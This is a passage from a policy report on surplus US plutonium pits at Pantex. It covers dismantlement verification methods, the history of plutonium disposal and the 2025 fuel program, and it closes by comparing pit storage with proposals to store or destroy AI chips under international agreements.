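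The Biden administration published the missing numbers in October 2021 but later resumed refusing to disclose such figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* describes two refusals, covering both the stockpile and the queue of retired warheads. The government refused again in February 2024, then released the figures five months later. The graph in that release was wrong for 2012 through 2023, and the NNSA had to correct it.

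Secrecy has hidden the size of the queue more than the stockpile total. The Federation's estimate of the 2023 stockpile was only 40 warheads away from the official number, so the argument that disclosing the total helps adversaries seems weak. The Federation underestimated the queue by about a third, and another country would need to know the queue's actual size to judge whether the United States was following through on its reductions. Opponents of disclosure also argue that the United States should wait for other countries to do the same.

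Publishing dismantlement figures is useful but does not verify them. If the United States overstated its dismantlements by 50 a year, outsiders would have no reliable way to notice. Satellites can show trucks and buildings but not what workers do inside a cell.

### Following a warhead without seeing inside it

To verify dismantlement, inspectors would need to confirm that the object entering Pantex was a real warhead, that workers took that same object apart, and that the pit in the final container came from it. They would have to do this without learning the warhead's design, which the United States keeps secret both to protect its own information and because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges it not to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons.

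A workable procedure might go as follows:

1. **Identify the warhead.** Inspectors attach a tag that is hard to copy, ideally while the warhead is still at a military base. A weapon taken from a missile chosen at random is more likely to be genuine than one the host selects for inspection.
2. **Seal the container.** A tamper-indicating seal shows whether anyone opened it during storage or transport. At Pantex, inspectors check the tag and seal again.
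3. **Search the room.** Before dismantlement, inspectors confirm that the bay or cell contains no hidden plutonium. They then seal or monitor every exit.
4. **Check everything that leaves.** Technicians dismantle the warhead in private. Inspectors measure each container that comes out, confirming that one holds plutonium without explosive and that the containers of explosive hold no plutonium.
5. **Search the room again and seal the pit.** Nothing nuclear should remain inside. The pit's container gets its own tag and seal, so that inspectors can find it again in storage.

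Each step depends on the one before, so if inspectors lose track of the container for an hour, they may have to establish again that it holds a warhead. Pantex would probably also need to set some rooms aside or schedule other work around the inspectors.

Inspectors could reduce the burden by testing a random sample, but that would not show that a country had declared every warhead it owns. To check that, they would need production records, visits to other sites and intelligence, and some uncertainty would remain.

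### Confirming that a container holds a pit

Plutonium emits gamma rays and neutrons that pass through a storage container, so inspectors can measure it without opening the container. But a detailed measurement can reveal the amount, composition and arrangement of the material. In 1989 American and Soviet scientists measured the gamma rays from a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. Their detector identified the nuclear materials inside, which showed both that the method worked and why governments would hesitate to allow it.

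#### Attribute tests

An attribute test checks whether an object has a few agreed properties. For a pit, these might be that it contains plutonium, that the plutonium is weapon-grade, and that there is more than a certain amount of it. The inspector learns only whether the pit passes.

To estimate the amount, the equipment combines two measurements. Neutrons come mostly from plutonium-240, so counting the ones that arrive together from single fissions gives the mass of that isotope. The gamma rays show what fraction of the plutonium it makes up. In simplified form:

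total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 / fraction that is plutonium-240

If the neutrons indicated 0.18 kilograms of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays showed that it made up 6 percent of the plutonium, the container would hold 3 kilograms. The display would show only that the amount exceeded the agreed minimum.

A low minimum mass protects the design but makes cheating easier. With a minimum of 1 kilogram, a country could put 1 kilogram of scrap plutonium in each container and keep 3-kilogram pits elsewhere. An attribute test confirms that a container holds suitable material, but not that the object inside is a pit, let alone one from a particular warhead. The test may be acceptable for monitoring a declared weight of plutonium, but it is a poor way to count dismantled warheads.

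#### Template comparisons

A template is the radiation pattern of an object that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors compare the patterns of other objects with it. Because the whole pattern must match, scrap plutonium is much less likely to pass this test than an attribute test.

The reserve at Pantex may suit this method well. If Spaulding is right that more than 5,000 of the pits share one design, a single template could cover about a third of the reserve. Inspectors would have to allow for each pit's age, because americium builds up over time and gradually changes the gamma rays the pit emits.

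The weak point is the original object, because if the host supplies a fake for the template, every matching fake will pass. Choosing the original from a deployed missile reduces this risk. The template must also stay where the host cannot alter it and, because it contains secret design information, where the inspectors cannot read it.

#### Information barriers

Both methods usually rely on an information barrier, a combination of hardware and software that processes the secret measurement and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. Both sides have to trust the device: the host that it can't leak anything else, and the inspectors that nobody has programmed it to show green regardless of the measurement.

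Those demands conflict because inspectors would like to take the equipment home and examine it after use, but the host will not release a machine that has measured a pit. Inspectors could instead choose two machines at random from a larger batch, use one and take the other apart. Simple electronics also help. Researchers at Princeton University built a prototype around a 1970s processor, partly because its designers could not have planned to sabotage an arms control inspection decades later.

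Another approach avoids recording the secret at all. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method based on zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from cryptography for proving a statement without revealing why it is true. Neutrons pass through the object and reach a set of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a count that a genuine object should bring up to the same total:

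final count = (N − T) + M

N is the agreed total, T is the count a genuine object adds at that detector, and M is the count the tested object adds. If a genuine object would add 300 and the total is 1,000, the host loads 700. If the tested object matches the genuine one, every detector reads about 1,000 and the inspectors learn nothing about the shape, but a different object produces an uneven pattern.

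The host could cheat by choosing starting counts that hide a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the reference object and which on the object being tested. Starting counts that hide the difference between the objects will expose it if the sets are swapped. A cheating host has a one-in-two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about a 3 percent chance over five rounds.

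The Princeton group demonstrated the principle in 2016 with arrangements of metal cubes. In 2025 researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy described a related scheme that uses a neural network to distinguish weapon components from decoys. They tested it on simulated objects. Neither experiment involved a real warhead. The method also has the main weakness of templates, which is that both sides must first agree that the reference object is genuine.

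### How far governments have got

In 1967, the United States tested whether inspectors could verify warhead dismantlement without learning classified information. In the exercise, called Field Test 34, inspectors watched workers at Pantex and other plants dismantle real and fake weapons under different levels of access. More access made the inspectors more confident but also exposed more classified information, and even limited access exposed some. Information barriers were a later attempt to avoid this trade-off.

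In March 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to inspect plutonium removed from each other's dismantled weapons. Specialists visited sites in both countries and discussed measurements, but regular inspections would have required an agreement to exchange classified information. Negotiations on that agreement stopped in 1995.

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed at Helsinki on March 21, 1997, that a future treaty, START III, would limit each side to 2,000 to 2,500 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2007. It would also be the first US-Russian arms treaty with measures to make warhead inventories and the destruction of warheads more transparent, so that neither side could quickly reverse its reductions.

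The Helsinki statement did not specify how inspections would work. Formal negotiations were to begin only after an earlier treaty, START II, took effect, and it never did. The treaty that the two countries signed instead, in 2002, did not provide for verifying dismantlement.

The Trilateral Initiative came closest to allowing outside inspection of stored pits. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began working out how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programs. The agency would have confirmed that sealed containers held weapon material and then checked that the material stayed out of weapons, but it would not have watched anyone dismantle a warhead.

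The participants settled on attribute tests with information barriers, which would let the agency accept material in classified shapes. In August 2000, in a related US program, Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system that tested a plutonium weapon component for six attributes. It checked for the presence of plutonium, its grade, age and mass, whether it was symmetrical, and whether it was metal instead of oxide. The officials saw the results but not the underlying data.

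By September 2002 the three parties had largely drafted a model agreement, and they declared their work complete. Neither country signed an agreement based on it. They had not settled exactly what material it would cover, how long inspections would last or who would pay, and both governments had lost interest. Russian scientists finished a prototype of the measuring system and demonstrated it in 2009. The failure was therefore mainly political, though the equipment still lacked the approval both governments would have needed for routine use.

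Later work has mostly involved countries without nuclear weapons. The United Kingdom and Norway began practicing dismantlement inspections in 2007, using mock weapons with a harmless substitute for the nuclear material. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States helped start in 2014, broke the process into 14 steps. In 2019 and 2022, participants in Germany rehearsed the steps around the dismantlement room and found the procedures workable.

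Exercises with mock weapons cannot test everything, because a host worried about real secrets may refuse access it would allow in an exercise, and a large plant has more rooms, staff and competing work. A useful trial at Pantex would start with a small group of retired warheads of one type and follow their pits into storage. The trial could begin without a treaty, but other countries would learn much more if their inspectors took part.

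## Attempts to put surplus pits permanently beyond weapon use

The United States has tried for about 30 years to dispose of its surplus weapon plutonium but has disposed of only a small part of it. By 2019 it had sent about 7 percent of the declared surplus to waste disposal, mostly leftovers from processing rather than pits. In May 2025 President Trump halted most of the disposal program and told the Energy Department to offer surplus plutonium to companies as reactor fuel. The offer seems to include few pits, if any, so most surplus pits at Pantex now have no active route out of storage.

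### The spent fuel standard

Plutonium is harder to dispose of than highly enriched uranium, the other main weapon material. Mixing weapon uranium with ordinary uranium makes it useless for bombs, and power companies will buy the mixture as fuel. No similar dilution works for plutonium, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994), because almost any mixture of its isotopes can be used in a weapon and fairly simple chemistry can separate it from other elements.

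Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, asked for the study in 1992. The study committee worried that someone might steal the surplus plutonium, that the United States or Russia might put it back into weapons, and that other governments would suspect the two countries of planning to do so.

The committee proposed the spent fuel standard, under which weapon plutonium should become "roughly as inaccessible for weapons use" as the plutonium in used fuel from civilian reactors. The National Academies' *Spent-Fuel Standard for Disposition of Excess Weapon Plutonium*, a follow-up study in 2000, quotes this original wording. Used fuel is heavy and intensely radioactive, so it is hard to steal or process.

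The committee chose this level because the world already had so much used fuel. It expected civilian fuel to contain more than 1,000 metric tons of plutonium sometime between 2000 and 2030. Once the weapon surplus was as hard to use as the plutonium in used fuel, anyone seeking plutonium would have no reason to prefer the surplus. Making the surplus even harder to use would take time and money without reducing the overall danger much.

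The protection fades as the radioactivity decays, so the committee's benchmark was fuel that had been out of the reactor for 20 to 30 years. The committee also wanted governments to guard used fuel and eventually bury it.

The spent fuel standard applies to the smallest item that someone could remove without cutting or melting it, such as one fuel assembly, so guards and vaults do not count toward it. The National Academies pointed out that otherwise a government could claim that intact pits met the standard if their vault was strong enough. The pits at Pantex are stored much like this, with guards and fences that protect them from thieves but do not stop the US government from using them again.

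### How each method changes the plutonium

Every disposal method starts by taking the pit apart. At Los Alamos, workers cut it open, remove the plutonium metal and convert it to plutonium oxide powder. To use the plutonium in a weapon again, the government would have to turn the powder back into metal and make a new pit. This is a much more serious obstacle for a country that can hardly make pits than for one with a working pit factory.

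Mixed-oxide fuel combines plutonium oxide with uranium oxide. Before the fuel goes into a reactor, a chemical plant can separate the plutonium fairly easily. In the reactor, some of the plutonium splits, the rest becomes less suitable for weapons, and the fuel becomes highly radioactive. Used mixed-oxide fuel contains about twice as much plutonium as ordinary used fuel, but the Academy judged it close enough to meet the standard. It recommended this method only if nobody reprocessed the used fuel to extract the plutonium.

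The Academy's other preferred method was vitrification, which mixes plutonium and radioactive waste into molten glass. The committee considered 2,200-kilogram glass logs containing 1.3 percent plutonium. Each log would hold about 29 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount in ten pits. A log would weigh about three times as much as a fuel assembly but would be about a third as radioactive after 30 years.

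The Energy Department later found it hard to mix plutonium and radioactive waste in the same glass. Glass that could hold enough plutonium had to be heated to about 1,475°C, but cesium, which provides the radiation barrier, evaporates above 1,200°C. The department decided instead to put the plutonium into ceramic pucks, stack cans of them inside a steel canister and pour radioactive glass around the cans. This was easier, but people questioned whether it met the standard, because the plutonium was no longer mixed with the waste.

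The government eventually chose to dilute the plutonium. Workers mix plutonium oxide with a material that makes the plutonium difficult to recover, then send the mixture to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository about 650 meters underground in a New Mexico salt formation. The diluted plutonium is still weapon-grade and has no strong radiation barrier, so it does not by itself meet the spent fuel standard, although burial makes theft very unlikely. The US government could still dig it up, but this would be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

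| Form | What a government would need to do to use it in a weapon | Meets the spent fuel standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Intact pit | Requalify it and certify a warhead that can take it | No |
| Plutonium oxide | Convert it to metal and make a new pit | No |
| Unused mixed-oxide fuel | Separate the plutonium chemically, then make a new pit | No |
| Used mixed-oxide fuel | Separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding, then make a new pit from poorer material | Yes |
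| Plutonium mixed into radioactive glass | Separate the plutonium behind heavy shielding, then make a new pit | Yes |
| Diluted and buried plutonium | Dig it up, separate it chemically, then make a new pit | Not without counting the burial |

None of these methods destroys all the plutonium. The Academy also considered ways to go further, such as launching the plutonium into space, diluting it in the ocean or splitting nearly all of it in reactors. It thought deep boreholes might prove as good as its two preferred methods, but scientists had studied them less by 1994.

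### Disabling pits while they wait

The Academy expected that reducing the surplus substantially would take at least a decade. In *'Pit-Stuffing'* (1998), Matthew Bunn, who had directed the staff work on the Academy's study, proposed making pits unusable much sooner by filling the hollow space inside each one with a material such as steel wire. The explosive could then no longer compress the plutonium enough to start a chain reaction. Los Alamos had developed the technique to make unsafe warheads harmless.

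Bunn estimated that filling a pit would take one person a minute or two, though safety procedures would make the job longer for a live warhead. At two minutes each, filling 10,800 surplus pits would take 360 hours. Opening and resealing the containers would take much longer. At 200 pits a month, its repackaging rate in the early 2000s, Pantex would finish in four and a half years.

The method could also simplify verification. Inspectors would watch the host country's technicians disable the warheads, then leave while the plant dismantled them in private. When the inspectors returned, an image of a small part of each pit could confirm that the wire was inside. The random tangle of wire might also serve as a fingerprint linking a pit to a particular warhead. Bunn thought the inspectors would learn very little about the design.

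To reuse a disabled pit, the government would have to cut it open, remove the wire and remanufacture the pit. The country's limited ability to make pits would slow this about as much as it would slow the reuse of plutonium oxide. But a disabled pit still contains several kilograms of plutonium metal, so the method does little to reduce the danger of theft. It is best suited to the period before disposal, when the main worry is that the government might decide to reuse the pits.

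Bunn wanted further studies to confirm that nobody could pull the wire out and that disabled pits would be safe to store and take apart. He also thought it very unlikely that either country would make thousands of fake disabled pits, partly because Russia's budget was then collapsing, though that argument is weaker today.

Neither government seems to have adopted the idea for arms control. Bunn's later chapter, *Transparent and Irreversible Dismantlement*, argued that the two countries could begin permanently disabling thousands of especially dangerous weapons within months of deciding to do so. The main obstacle may be that disabling a pit gives up the option of reusing it, which the United States has usually preferred to keep.

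### The agreement with Russia and the cancelled fuel plant

In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 metric tons of weapon plutonium. According to the National Academies, the United States planned to turn 25.5 metric tons into mixed-oxide fuel and immobilize the other 8.5 with radioactive waste. Russia planned to use all of its share as fuel. The Bush administration dropped immobilization in 2002, which left the United States dependent on the fuel plant. A 2010 amendment let Russia burn its plutonium in fast reactors, a type it already operated.

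Construction of the American fuel plant began at Savannah River in 2007. As its expected cost grew, the Obama administration proposed diluting the plutonium instead. CSIS dates the cancellation to the end of that administration, but work continued until the Trump administration terminated the contract in October 2018. The plant never made any fuel, and the NNSA is now converting the building into a pit factory.

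The change of method also led to a dispute with Russia. In April 2016 President Vladimir Putin complained that the United States could later recover plutonium it had only diluted and buried. He suspended the agreement that October. Russia's conditions for resuming it included an end to US sanctions and a smaller US military presence in NATO countries near Russia.

Putin's objection had some technical basis, because dilution, unlike burning the plutonium in a reactor, would not change its isotopic mix. But Russia's other conditions suggest that the method was not the main reason for the suspension. Russia also kept an advantage, since it could later reprocess its spent fast-reactor fuel and reuse the remaining plutonium.

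Russia said in 2016 that it would still keep the plutonium covered by the agreement out of weapons. On October 8, 2025, the lower house of its parliament voted to withdraw from the agreement altogether, and Putin signed the law later that month. By then Trump had halted most US plutonium dilution.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had continued with its share despite the suspension. In April 2024, the agency's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2024) formally chose dilution for the full 34 metric tons, a decision that lasted 13 months.

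### Why most of the surplus is still in pits

The total amount of plutonium sent to waste disposal stayed at about 4.4 metric tons between 2011 and 2019. The Energy Department has diluted and buried more since then, but did not give a total when it described the program in June 2026.

Clarke writes that the department blended some of the surplus into mixed-oxide fuel before turning to dilution. The US fuel effort got no further than a few test assemblies made in France, which a South Carolina reactor began burning in 2005.

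It was easier to start with plutonium that was already outside pits, because no weapon components had to be taken apart. Taking pits apart requires a special facility, and the United States never built the large one it had planned for Savannah River. That left Los Alamos, whose plutonium building is also supposed to make new pits. CSIS reports that the laboratory has had difficulty producing the oxide it promised for dilution.

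Making new pits has usually taken priority over disposing of old ones. Defense Daily's *NNSA Kicks Can on Facility Crucial to Disposing of Old Warhead* reports that the NNSA acknowledged its drive to make new pits had delayed disposal. To convert 10,800 surplus pits in 25 years, the United States would have to take apart about 430 a year, more than five times the number of new pits it plans to make each year. Taking a pit apart is easier than making one, but both jobs need plutonium workers, secure rooms and gloveboxes.

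Legal pressure has also favored removing plutonium other than the pits at Pantex. South Carolina sued over the plutonium the Energy Department had brought to Savannah River for the fuel plant, and in a 2020 settlement the department agreed to remove 9.5 metric tons from the state by the end of 2037. Texas has no comparable agreement covering Pantex. Keeping the pits there costs less in any one year than disposing of them, and keeps them available for reuse.

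### The change of policy in 2025 and 2026

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order on the nuclear industry that directed the energy secretary to stop diluting surplus plutonium, except where the department had legal obligations to South Carolina (Federal Register, 2025). The department was instead to process the plutonium into a form that companies could use to make fuel for advanced reactors.

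The Department of Energy (2025) applied the halt in its 2026 budget request, writing that future funding for plutonium disposal would depend on "further analysis of plutonium stocks." An exception to the halt allows some dilution to continue at Savannah River but does not cover the surplus pits in Texas.

The department invited applications on October 21, 2025. According to World Nuclear News' *Oklo selected for US surplus plutonium programme*, it wanted detailed plans for recycling and processing the plutonium. It had expected to announce its choices by December 31, as Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*, reported from the Financial Times. It selected five companies in April 2026, according to S&P Global's *US DOE negotiating with reactor developers to use surplus plutonium for fuel* (2026):

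- Exodys Energy
- Flibe Energy
- Oklo
- SHINE Technologies
- Standard Nuclear

Selection only gave the companies the right to negotiate. The Department of Energy said in June that they would have to pay for any processing plant, including its design, construction, operation and decommissioning. They must also submit plans for transporting, guarding and disposing of the plutonium. The department has not announced that any company has received plutonium under the program.

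### Whether the offer includes pits from Pantex

Of the 19.7 metric tons on offer, only the weapon-grade plutonium that is not already oxide, about 1 metric ton, could still be in pits.

Judging by the public evidence, the present offer probably includes few pits from Pantex and possibly none. News reports can make Pantex's role look larger. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, says that surplus plutonium is in South Carolina, Texas and New Mexico, which is true of the whole surplus but does not show which sites would supply the companies. Danly's earlier proposal would have drawn on pits, but the department has not said that it adopted that part.

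The department could add pits later, but they would still have to be converted to oxide first, whether the plutonium is used as fuel or buried. That requirement has kept most of the surplus in pits. CSIS expects preparing plutonium for reactors to burden Los Alamos even more than preparing it for dilution did.

No public official document seems to show that the government has formally taken declared surplus back for weapons. CSIS assumes that life extension programs have reduced the surplus since 2012, but gives no source. These programs mostly reuse pits from warheads of the same type, which the government can keep for defense without drawing on the surplus. Outsiders would find it much harder to detect swaps of individual pits between the defense and surplus stocks, of the kind campaigners reported in the early 2000s.

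The three Democrats in Congress who wanted to keep usable pits saw the surplus as a possible military resource. CSIS found this surprising from one of them, Senator Ed Markey, who had earlier wanted to limit new production to 30 pits a year. The two positions are compatible if old pits can replace new ones, but keeping them for that purpose undermines the promise that surplus plutonium will never return to weapons.

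### The dispute over using plutonium as fuel

The Energy Department argues that the program would turn an expensive liability into a useful fuel. It estimates that dilution would cost about $20 billion, while under the program the companies would pay for their own plants. Companies told S&P Global that access to plutonium would help them deploy reactors sooner. That could matter for some new designs because they need more concentrated fuel than ordinary reactors do, and few suppliers provide it.

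The United States imports nearly all its uranium, and the administration wants to quadruple nuclear generating capacity by 2050, partly to power AI data centers. Surplus plutonium could help start a few new reactors but could not supply a large industry for long. In 1994 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the expected weapon surplus would fuel the world's existing reactors for only a few months, and the present offer is much smaller.

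In principle, using the plutonium as reactor fuel could also make it harder to reuse in weapons than diluting it would, because a reactor would change its isotopes and surround it with radioactive waste. But this works only if companies burn the fuel and leave the remaining plutonium in it. The department also wants the program to encourage recycling technology, and each time companies extract plutonium from used fuel, they return it to a form that is easier to use in weapons.

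The plutonium would be most vulnerable before it reached a reactor. The Academy recommended guarding separated plutonium as strictly as intact nuclear weapons, which would be demanding for new companies building their first plants. The department promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, told the Financial Times that he did not trust the federal government to impose the right standards.

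According to a letter released by the Office of Senator Ed Markey (2025), 20 metric tons of plutonium would be enough for about 2,000 bombs. This assumes 10 kilograms per bomb, which is more than a skilled designer would need. Most of the material on offer is not weapon-grade, but the Academy found that even a fairly simple design using reactor-grade plutonium could produce an explosion of at least 1 or 2 kilotons.

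Markey and the other Democrats also object to the example the program would set. Since the Ford and Carter administrations, the United States has generally discouraged other countries from separating plutonium from used fuel. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, warned that plutonium fuel could encourage countries without nuclear weapons to develop technology that would help them build them. Exports of that technology by US companies would be a larger danger than the theft of the original 20 metric tons.

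The financial case is uncertain. According to CSIS, the Democrats' letter puts the cost of dilution at $20 billion and the cost of processing the plutonium at $49 billion. The higher figure appears to come from a 2018 estimate for the cancelled mixed-oxide program, so it is a poor guide to what the new companies would spend. But that program's failure shows how difficult and expensive plutonium fuel can be. If a company went bankrupt with plutonium on its site, the government would probably have to take over.

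Fuel made from surplus plutonium also has no ready market. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, reports that no US reactors now use mixed-oxide fuel. Most ordinary reactors could use it in principle, but they would need new licenses, and the selected companies mainly want to supply advanced reactors that are not yet in commercial operation.

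Critics have also raised a possible conflict of interest, because Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until February 2025. Clarke reports that Wright sold his shares before joining the department, which removes the most direct financial interest but has not satisfied Markey.

On September 8, 2026, the South Carolina Environmental Law Project (2026) wrote to the department on behalf of Nuclear Watch New Mexico and others, demanding a new environmental study before any change to the department's disposal plans. Its lawyers had already won a case that forced the NNSA to study the effects of making new pits. Another successful lawsuit might temporarily stop the transfers, but it would not by itself restart dilution or provide a place to take the Pantex pits apart.

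## What the stored pits suggest about storing AI chips instead of destroying them

Some proposals for international AI agreements would gather the most powerful AI chips into monitored facilities. Governments would have to decide whether to destroy the chips, store them switched off or allow limited use. The history of the pits is mainly a warning about storage. The United States kept control of its surplus pits, the hardest part of a warhead to replace, and most of them are still in storage decades later. Inspectors could check chips much more easily than pits, but a government could return chips to use much faster.

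### What the proposals would do with the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would try to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Training such a model would probably take an enormous number of calculations on specialized chips, so the coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor the chips to enforce the ban.

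Each country would have to place every sizable group of AI chips in a declared facility within 120 days. The threshold is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 data-center chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centers could stay where they are, with inspectors on site. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, but would still own them.

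Scher and colleagues would let owners keep running existing AI models. If inspectors could not tell whether chips were being used for something prohibited, the owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. The draft's commentary also considers destroying the chips, which would lengthen the "breakout time," the time a country would need to build superintelligence after deciding to break the agreement. If the factories that make the chips were gone too, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided that the extra time was not clearly worth giving up the benefits of existing AI, because they think monitoring can work.

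The proposal does call for strict rules on chips that nobody needs. Broken and surplus chips would count as working chips until the coalition certified their destruction, and owners could not destroy them without supervision. Governments might buy broken chips cheaply so that nobody could repair them and use them in secret.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could track chips with methods borrowed from nuclear treaties. Baker presents this as a test of feasibility, not a policy recommendation. Countries would be allowed to keep data-center chips only in declared factories, data centers, storage sites and "elimination facilities," or briefly in transit between them. Inspectors and cameras would watch the chips being destroyed. Alternatively, a treaty could require countries to store chips for a set period first, so that they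 would be obsolete or unusable when they reached the elimination facility.

Later work has focused on monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals and finds that only the MIRI draft calls for gathering chips into monitored facilities. The paper adopts that approach and treats a complete shutdown as the last resort. Inspectors who found hidden chips would monitor them or have them dismantled.

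The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published another proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China would jointly track 98.5 percent of chips through audited sites, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

### Where chips resemble pits

Baker draws comparisons with treaties on missiles, nuclear material and nuclear tests, and Scher and colleagues cite similar precedents. Baker finds that the best verification systems under those treaties have had no known major failures. But none of those treaties put the pits from dismantled US warheads under inspection, so that record provides little evidence about long-term storage of weapon parts. The comparisons with pits below are inferred from the US record and do not come from the AI proposals.

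Storing chips would most resemble storing pits in that the part hardest to replace survives. The NNSA counts a warhead as dismantled while its pit is still whole. Parties to an AI agreement could make a similar mistake if they counted closed data centers and ignored what happened to the chips. A country can replace a building more easily than advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. A country cut off from these suppliers would have good reason to keep its old chips.

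Pantex can also build a stored pit into another warhead, just as technicians can put a stored chip back into a server. In both cases, the owner doesn't have to make the most difficult component again.

Relabeling is a weaker parallel between pits and chips, at least under the MIRI draft. The US has declared its surplus plutonium by total weight, so the government can exchange one pit for another. Scher and colleagues would instead require a register of the chips in each covered group, with serial numbers where available and an update every 90 days. Surplus chips would still count as working chips, so an owner would gain nothing by calling them surplus.

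A government could still try to place its chips in a more favorable category. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centers, and its technical body could exempt activities it considers safe. Both provisions may be reasonable, but each would give a government a reason to argue that particular chips qualified. The Energy Department has similarly kept many pits out of the surplus by classing them as useful for national security.

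A backlog could also form, as it has with retired US warheads and surplus plutonium, because the draft doesn't set a date by which owners must destroy unwanted chips. Baker's storage period would create a backlog on purpose. Pit storage was also supposed to be temporary, but Baker's approach could work if the storage period had a fixed end.

The cost of compensating owners could also delay destruction. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Buying a tenth of them at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost about $63 billion. The real price might be much lower because many of the chips would be old, but a government that had agreed to destroy chips could still easily put off paying.

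### Where the comparison fails

#### Inspectors can look at a chip

Inspectors cannot examine a pit closely without learning secrets about weapon design. AI chips are commercial products, and although their makers have trade secrets to protect, an inspector can read the serial numbers, count the chips in a rack and watch a machine shred them. The owners' data and software are more sensitive, but owners could remove most of that before storage or destruction.

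Baker suggests that inspectors pick serial numbers at random from a site's records and ask to see those chips. Checking 300 chips would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing if 1 percent of the site's chips were gone, but about a 26 percent chance if 0.1 percent were. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1 percent is 100 chips, well over the draft's limit for an unmonitored group. Inspectors would therefore also need seals, cameras and searches of anything leaving the site.

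*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that people may be able to forge serial numbers on both chips and racks. A country could then show inspectors a cheap substitute with the right number. Inspectors could guard against this by running a test on some of the chips, which no one could do with a pit.

Watching chips being destroyed proves only that those chips are gone. Suppose a country owned 1 million chips, declared 950,000 of them and destroyed 90 percent of those. It would have 145,000 left, 53 percent more than the 95,000 the other side expected. Storage has the same weakness, since inspectors can seal only the chips they know about.

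Finding every chip may be the hardest part of any such agreement. The owners of about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips are known, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, but researchers have traced only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. That search covered only large facilities, and governments could find many more. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would probably know about large clusters but might miss small secret ones. Meeting Plan A's target of 98.5 percent would still leave about 300,000 of today's chips untracked.

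#### Stored chips can return to use quickly

Making the first extra warheads with stored pits would probably take about three years, even in a favorable case. Unlike pits, chips don't need explosives, a secondary or certification. The owner of an intact data center that had been switched off could probably restart it within days. Chips stored in crates would take longer because they would need servers, networking, power and cooling, but an owner could prepare these in advance.

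Scher and colleagues calculated how long different numbers of H100s would take to reach the banned level of training. They also set out when authorities should have found groups of each size:

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Target for finding groups this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
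| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues set the training limit slightly below the computation used to train leading models in mid-2025, so crossing it would not produce superintelligence. A training run a thousand times larger than the limit would take 100,000 H100 chips nearly four months, which might give other countries time to respond. But they would have to respond within days or months, whereas they would have years to respond to a country building warheads, because warheads are difficult to build.

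This makes destruction more valuable for chips than the comparison with pits first suggests. Inspectors at a chip store could quickly raise the alarm if a government began removing the chips, but they could not stop it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider shutdown reliable partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one place, but the operator could presumably restore it from there too.

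#### Chips have other uses and become obsolete

A surplus pit has little value outside a weapons program. AI chips can run useful services, so their owners would lose money while the chips were switched off and would press for permission to use them. This is the main argument for allowing limited use, but such use is hard to verify. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods points out that most chips that run AI models can also train new ones.

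The weapons laboratories estimate that most types of pit should remain usable for at least 85 years, while Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years in service. Factories also keep adding newer chips to the 20.2 million that already exist, so a fixed store of chips will usually matter less each year.

The draft would let the coalition limit chip production to prevent stockpiling, and such limits could keep old chips important for longer by reducing the supply of new ones. Better training methods could have the same effect by letting people do more with the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of AI ability have fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, 1,000 chips could do work that would have required 243,000 at the start. The draft would restrict research partly for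 this reason. Baker's idea of storing chips until they are obsolete therefore depends on chips improving faster than training methods, and an agreement that capped chip production could undermine it.

### Design choices the pit record bears on

#### Who holds the chips

The United States owns the pits at Pantex, guards them and decides what happens to them. Other countries can do little if it decides to reuse them. The MIRI draft would add inspectors, but most chips would still be in the country that might want to use them again.

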